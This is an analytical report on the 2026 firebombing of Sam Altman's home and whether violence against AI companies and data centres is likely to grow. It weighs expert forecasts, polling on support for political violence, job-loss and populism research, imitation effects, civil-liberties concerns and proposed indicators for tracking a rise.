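OpenAI condemned violence but did not ask its critics to be silent. Its statement, carried by KRDO, called robust debate "an important part of a healthy democracy". Three months later, employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public warning about AI, so the attack evidently did not make such warnings unacceptable. New York paused construction of the largest data centres that same month, but neither event shows that the attack helped. Residents had been campaigning about electricity and water long before April.

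Online reactions are a poor guide to public opinion. Roytburg (2026), in *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house*, described a generational divide, and GNET (2026) found expressions of sympathy after the attack. But people who post about a crime are not a representative sample, and someone who jokes about an executive's burning gate may have no view on AI regulation.

Even good polls could easily miss an effect. If two polls each question 1,000 different people, a change of less than about four percentage points could be due to chance, so a change the size of the one in support for Friends of the Earth would be too small to detect. Later polls also reflect other events, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, which brought the fear of extinction to a far larger audience.

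Donations and membership would be easier to track, because AI safety groups could compare their monthly figures before and after April. But a rise would be hard to interpret, since some people might join because the attack had drawn their attention to the danger, and others to support a peaceful alternative.

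## Is violence against AI likely to grow?

More attacks on AI companies, their staff or their buildings are likely, but there is little evidence that such violence will become common. Most researchers and police who predict growth have not given a probability or said which incidents they would count, so their forecasts are hard to check.

### Forecasts made before April 2026

In August 2025, Mauro Lubrano warned of a possible surge in anti-technology extremism. He expected job losses and other effects of AI to encourage anarchists and eco-extremists (Combs, *Anti-tech extremism*, 2025). A month later, RANE, a company that sells risk analysis, called AI "very likely" to strengthen extremist ideologies and create new ones, leading to violence in the coming years (*The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI*, 2025). RANE reasoned that AI had not yet disrupted many lives and that a backlash would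 follow when it did. In November, The Soufan Center (2025) predicted that anti-AI violence would have no single ideology and would grow out of a mix of personal, economic and political grievances.

The Soufan Center's forecast has been the most accurate so far. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home feared human extinction, whoever shot at a councillor's door in Indianapolis objected to data centres, and the saboteurs who cut Berlin's power in early 2026 opposed fossil fuels as well as AI. Lubrano's forecast fits Europe better than the United States. In November 2025, for example, anarchists set fire to the construction site of an AI data centre in Meudon, near Paris. RANE was right to expect attacks, but nobody accused in the most prominent cases is known to have lost a job to AI.

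Late in 2025, Philadelphia's police department wrote that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" data centres, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This forecast would be hard to prove wrong, because someone can be interested in a target without ever attacking it.

### Forecasts made since

Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, expected sabotage and other low-level attacks to continue, with occasional attacks on prominent people. He argued that this violence tends to escalate because people who attack executives want others to copy them, and people who attack power lines or data centres hope to speed up the collapse of the technological system.

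Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* says that low-level terrorist attacks of all kinds may become more frequent, because they need little planning and are hard to detect. But it mentions opposition to technology only briefly, as one of several additional concerns of left-wing and anarchist extremists. Looking five years ahead, New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau warned that a "chaotic atmosphere" caused by AI might lead to large protests, civil unrest and anti-technology violence, according to The Debrief's *New Report Highlights Official Concerns Over Anti-Tech Extremism in U.S.*

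Leaders of AI companies have mostly predicted economic upheaval, not violence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level office jobs in several professions within one to five years. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who wrote *Beyond Misuse*, thinks such predictions can inflame grievances because they present the upheaval as inevitable (The National, 2026). AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* (2026) reports that large AI firms are hiring counter-terrorism experts, so they seem to expect some violence. AI forecasters have written far more about what AI systems will be able to do than about attacks on the people who build them.

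Past attacks give a rough estimate of the chance of another. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, there has been one well-documented alleged attempt to kill somebody out of fear of AI. If such attacks happen independently at a steady but unknown rate, a standard Bayesian estimate (using the Jeffreys prior) of the chance of at least one more in the next year is 1 − (*T* / (*T* + 1))^1.5, where *T* is the number of years over which the one attack is counted. The chance is about 28% counting from ChatGPT's release (*T* = 4) and about 65% counting only from the start of 2026 (*T* ≈ 1). The longer period uses more evidence, but the shorter one may be a better guide if recent advances in AI have made attacks more likely.

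### Job loss

*Beyond Misuse* makes the most developed argument that AI will create conditions for violence. When software replaces a worker or denies someone a benefit, often no single person made the decision. Veilleux-Lepage calls this the "accountability gap" and argues that it redirects anger towards visible targets such as executives, local officials and buildings. He adds that AI spreads faster than governments can provide retraining or new legal protections, so people may conclude that lawful complaint is useless.

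The accountability gap could also make violence less likely. Veilleux-Lepage notes that people are more likely to act on a grievance when they can blame somebody in particular, so some displaced workers may blame the economy in general and attack nobody. He acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people have these grievances, while fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on them. He therefore presents the grievances as necessary but not sufficient for violence, and does not predict how many attacks there will be.

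Research on earlier technologies shows that lost work can lead to violence. In 1830 English farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that riots were much more likely in parishes where newspapers had advertised the machines. The machines were more useful where the soil suited wheat, and the economists used this difference between parishes to show that the machines probably helped to cause the unrest. But most of those labourers could not vote, and the law banned kinds of strikes that workers now take for granted.

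In modern democracies, the clearest effect of automation is on voting. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied 13 western European countries and found that people more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right. Perceived loss of status may matter more than lost income. *Beyond Misuse* cites research by Noam Gidron and Peter Hall in which people's sense of declining social standing predicted support for the radical right better than their material position did. AI could threaten the status of well-paid professionals by making their skills seem ordinary.

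Unemployment is also linked to some political crime. Armin Falk and colleagues found that German states with higher unemployment in the late 1990s recorded more right-wing extremist crime, though many of those offences were not violent. The offenders did not generally blame machines, which suggests that severe job loss could increase political crime against targets such as migrants or politicians without increasing it against AI.

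Some early effects of AI on employment have appeared in hiring. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Someone who never gets a first job has no former employer to blame and no workmates to strike with. If that person turned to violence, the police would find the motive hard to recognise because no dismissal would be on record.

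### Populist anger

Opposition to AI crosses party lines. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Age and sex make a larger difference. An NBC poll in March 2026, cited in *Beyond Misuse*, measured AI's net favourability (the share of people with a positive view minus the share with a negative one). It was −44 among people aged 18 to 34 and −41 among women aged 18 to 49, but +2 among men over 50.

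These polls are of little use for predicting who might commit violence. Women under 50 are among the groups most hostile to AI, but 12 of the 13 people arrested for left-wing and anarchist terrorism in the European Union in 2025 were men, according to Europol. Young men have more often committed political violence, and many of them also dislike AI, but millions of people who dislike AI will never hurt anyone.

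Populism, the belief that a corrupt elite is exploiting ordinary people, has a closer connection with approval of violence. *Who Supports Political Violence?* (Armaly and Enders, 2024) found that populism, a sense of victimhood, authoritarianism and white identity were among the strongest predictors of Americans' support for violence. *Fear of social change and political illiberalism mediate populism’s link to support* (Dolan, 2023) described a study that traced part of this connection to fear of social change. AI could strengthen that fear, especially if a few very rich companies appear to be imposing it on everybody else. But populists also win elections, and opponents of data centres have already voted out several local officials.

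### Imitation

One attack can also inspire another. Lubrano (2026) writes in *A Silent Escalation* that the suspect in the Altman case, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" technology executives months before the attack. The word refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, Brian Thompson, in December 2024. If the report is right, that killing influenced how Moreno-Gama thought about violence, although his fear of AI came from elsewhere.

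The effect of imitation depends on how many further attacks each attack inspires. If the average is 0.1, a single attack leads to about 1.1 attacks in total, including the original. An average of 0.5 leads to a total of two, and an average of one or more could keep the violence going indefinitely. Nobody has measured this average for attacks on AI. Some news reports counted gunfire near Altman's home two days after the firebombing as a second attack, but OpenAI said the gunfire was unrelated to him. No other attack on an AI executive appears to have been reported in the eight months after the firebombing, which suggests that imitation has been weak so far. Eight months is a short time, however, and the attack on Altman's home came 16 months after Thompson was killed.

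### Do people approve of attacks?

Some internet users celebrated the firebombing, and Lubrano noted that one wrote it "should be a nightly occurrence". No pollster appears to have asked a representative sample of the public whether it approved, so the closest evidence comes from the UnitedHealthcare case. In an Emerson College poll of 1,000 American voters in December 2024, 68% called the killer's actions unacceptable and 17% called them acceptable. Among voters aged 18 to 29, 41% said acceptable and 40% unacceptable. If that group contained about 200 people, the margin of error for the 41% figure is about seven percentage points.

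Estimates of general support for political violence vary enormously with the question.

- In PRRI's *Political Violence in America* (2026), 20% of Americans agreed that patriots "may have to resort to violence" to save the country, and 77% disagreed.
- Polarization Research Lab's *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat* (2025) found that fewer than 1% endorsed acts such as murdering a political opponent.

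People can agree that violence may be necessary someday without approving of a murder. Inattentive answers inflate the figures further, as Sean Westwood and colleagues showed in 2022. If 3% of people truly support violence and a fifth of those surveyed choose "yes" or "no" at random, measured support will be about 12%, most of it from people who did not read the question.

Good Authority's *Here's new evidence on American support for political violence* (2026) described a survey that asked people to name the person doing the most harm to America. Many then supported aggression or even violence against that person. A survey that asks only about violence in general could therefore miss hostility to a particular AI executive.

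Support for political violence does not seem to be rising in the United States. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, have surveyed Americans repeatedly since 2022. *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence* found that support fell in 2023 and hardly changed in 2024. A preliminary paper listed in *Political Violence*, from the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, found a decrease in mid-2026, after the attack on Altman's home. These surveys cover political violence in general, so they could miss a rise in support for violence against AI alone.

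### Reasons to expect little growth

Attacks motivated by AI are rare even compared with other terrorism. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, counted 750 terrorist attacks and plots in the United States between January 1994 and early July 2025, or about 24 a year across all ideologies (CSIS 2025). Even the Volcano Group, the most persistent of the European saboteurs, has carried out about one attack a year since 2011. Lubrano counts at least 13.

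European terrorism figures show no surge either. Europol recorded 32 left-wing and anarchist attacks in 2023, 21 in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Lubrano says these made up 36% of all terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025, but Europol's table gives 12 of 45, or 27%. The 36% matches Europol's figure for 2024. The decline is weak evidence about violence against AI, because most of these attacks had other motives and governments do not always classify sabotage as terrorism.

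People who oppose AI can also still get results lawfully. They have blocked data centres, won local elections and persuaded New York to pause the largest projects. The main protest groups reject violence. This could change if people with no local project to block, such as those who fear human extinction, saw governments ignore them while AI became much more powerful.

### Official labels and civil liberties

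Authorities disagree on how to classify violence against AI. Europol covers hostility to technology in its chapter on left-wing and anarchist terrorism. Lubrano objects that far-right extremists have also attacked telephone masts, and that the suspects in the American cases had no known ties to either side. American agencies increasingly use a separate label, "anti-tech extremism". WIRED's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* (2026) draws on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from federal agencies and regional intelligence centres.

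The label "anti-tech extremism" is broad enough to worry civil libertarians. Philadelphia's police monitored social media posts that criticised data centres. A bulletin in Virginia warned that conspiracy theorists might scout technology sites, according to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*. Critics quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* fear that such work could lead to surveillance and prosecution of peaceful opponents.

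A September 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism adds to their concern. It lists "anti-capitalism" as a common motive for political violence, and many lawful critics of AI companies also criticise capitalism. The FBI's rules forbid investigations based only on constitutionally protected speech, but local police can circulate a bulletin without opening an investigation, and the people it describes may never find out.

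*Beyond Misuse* and Lubrano both warn that treating critics as a security threat could increase violence by convincing them that lawful protest is pointless. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, describes PauseAI and Stop AI as expressions of public concern rather than extremism. Police can investigate people who are preparing an attack without keeping records on lawful critics.

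### Signs that violence is increasing

Researchers would notice a rise sooner if they agreed in advance on what to count. Lubrano points out that no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks exists, and that existing databases often file them under other causes. Small numbers are also easy to misread. Just Security (2025) criticised CSIS for warning of historically high left-wing terrorism on the basis of five attacks and plots in about seven months. If the long-run average for such a period were three attacks and plots, five or more would still occur by chance about 18% of the time.

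The following measures would be easier to interpret. The thresholds are suggestions, and each count should use the same sources every year.

| Indicator | What to count | Sign of a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on people | Alleged violence against AI staff or their homes, with a statement from the attacker that cites AI | Four or more in a year |
| Attacks on property | Fires, explosions or sabotage at AI companies, data centres or their power supplies, with a claim that names AI | Twice the previous three-year average, and at least five more attacks than that average |
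| Foiled plots | Criminal charges that allege both a specific AI target and a step towards attacking it | Three or more in a year |
| Imitation | Attackers whose own writings praise an earlier attack on AI | Two or more in a year |
| Serious threats | Threats that police judge credible, per 1,000 employees, at companies that have not changed their reporting rules | An increase of half in two successive years |
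| Public approval | Attentive respondents who say that a specific, described attack on AI staff was justified | A rise of five percentage points between surveys of at least 2,000 people |
| Splits in protest groups | Members expelled for advocating violence who then form or join another group | Any group with three or more such members |

The threshold of four attacks on people is based on an assumed average of one a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce four or more attacks in only about 2% of years, but three or more in about 8%. Attacks over local data centres need a separate count, because a rise in those could reflect more construction rather than greater hostility to AI.
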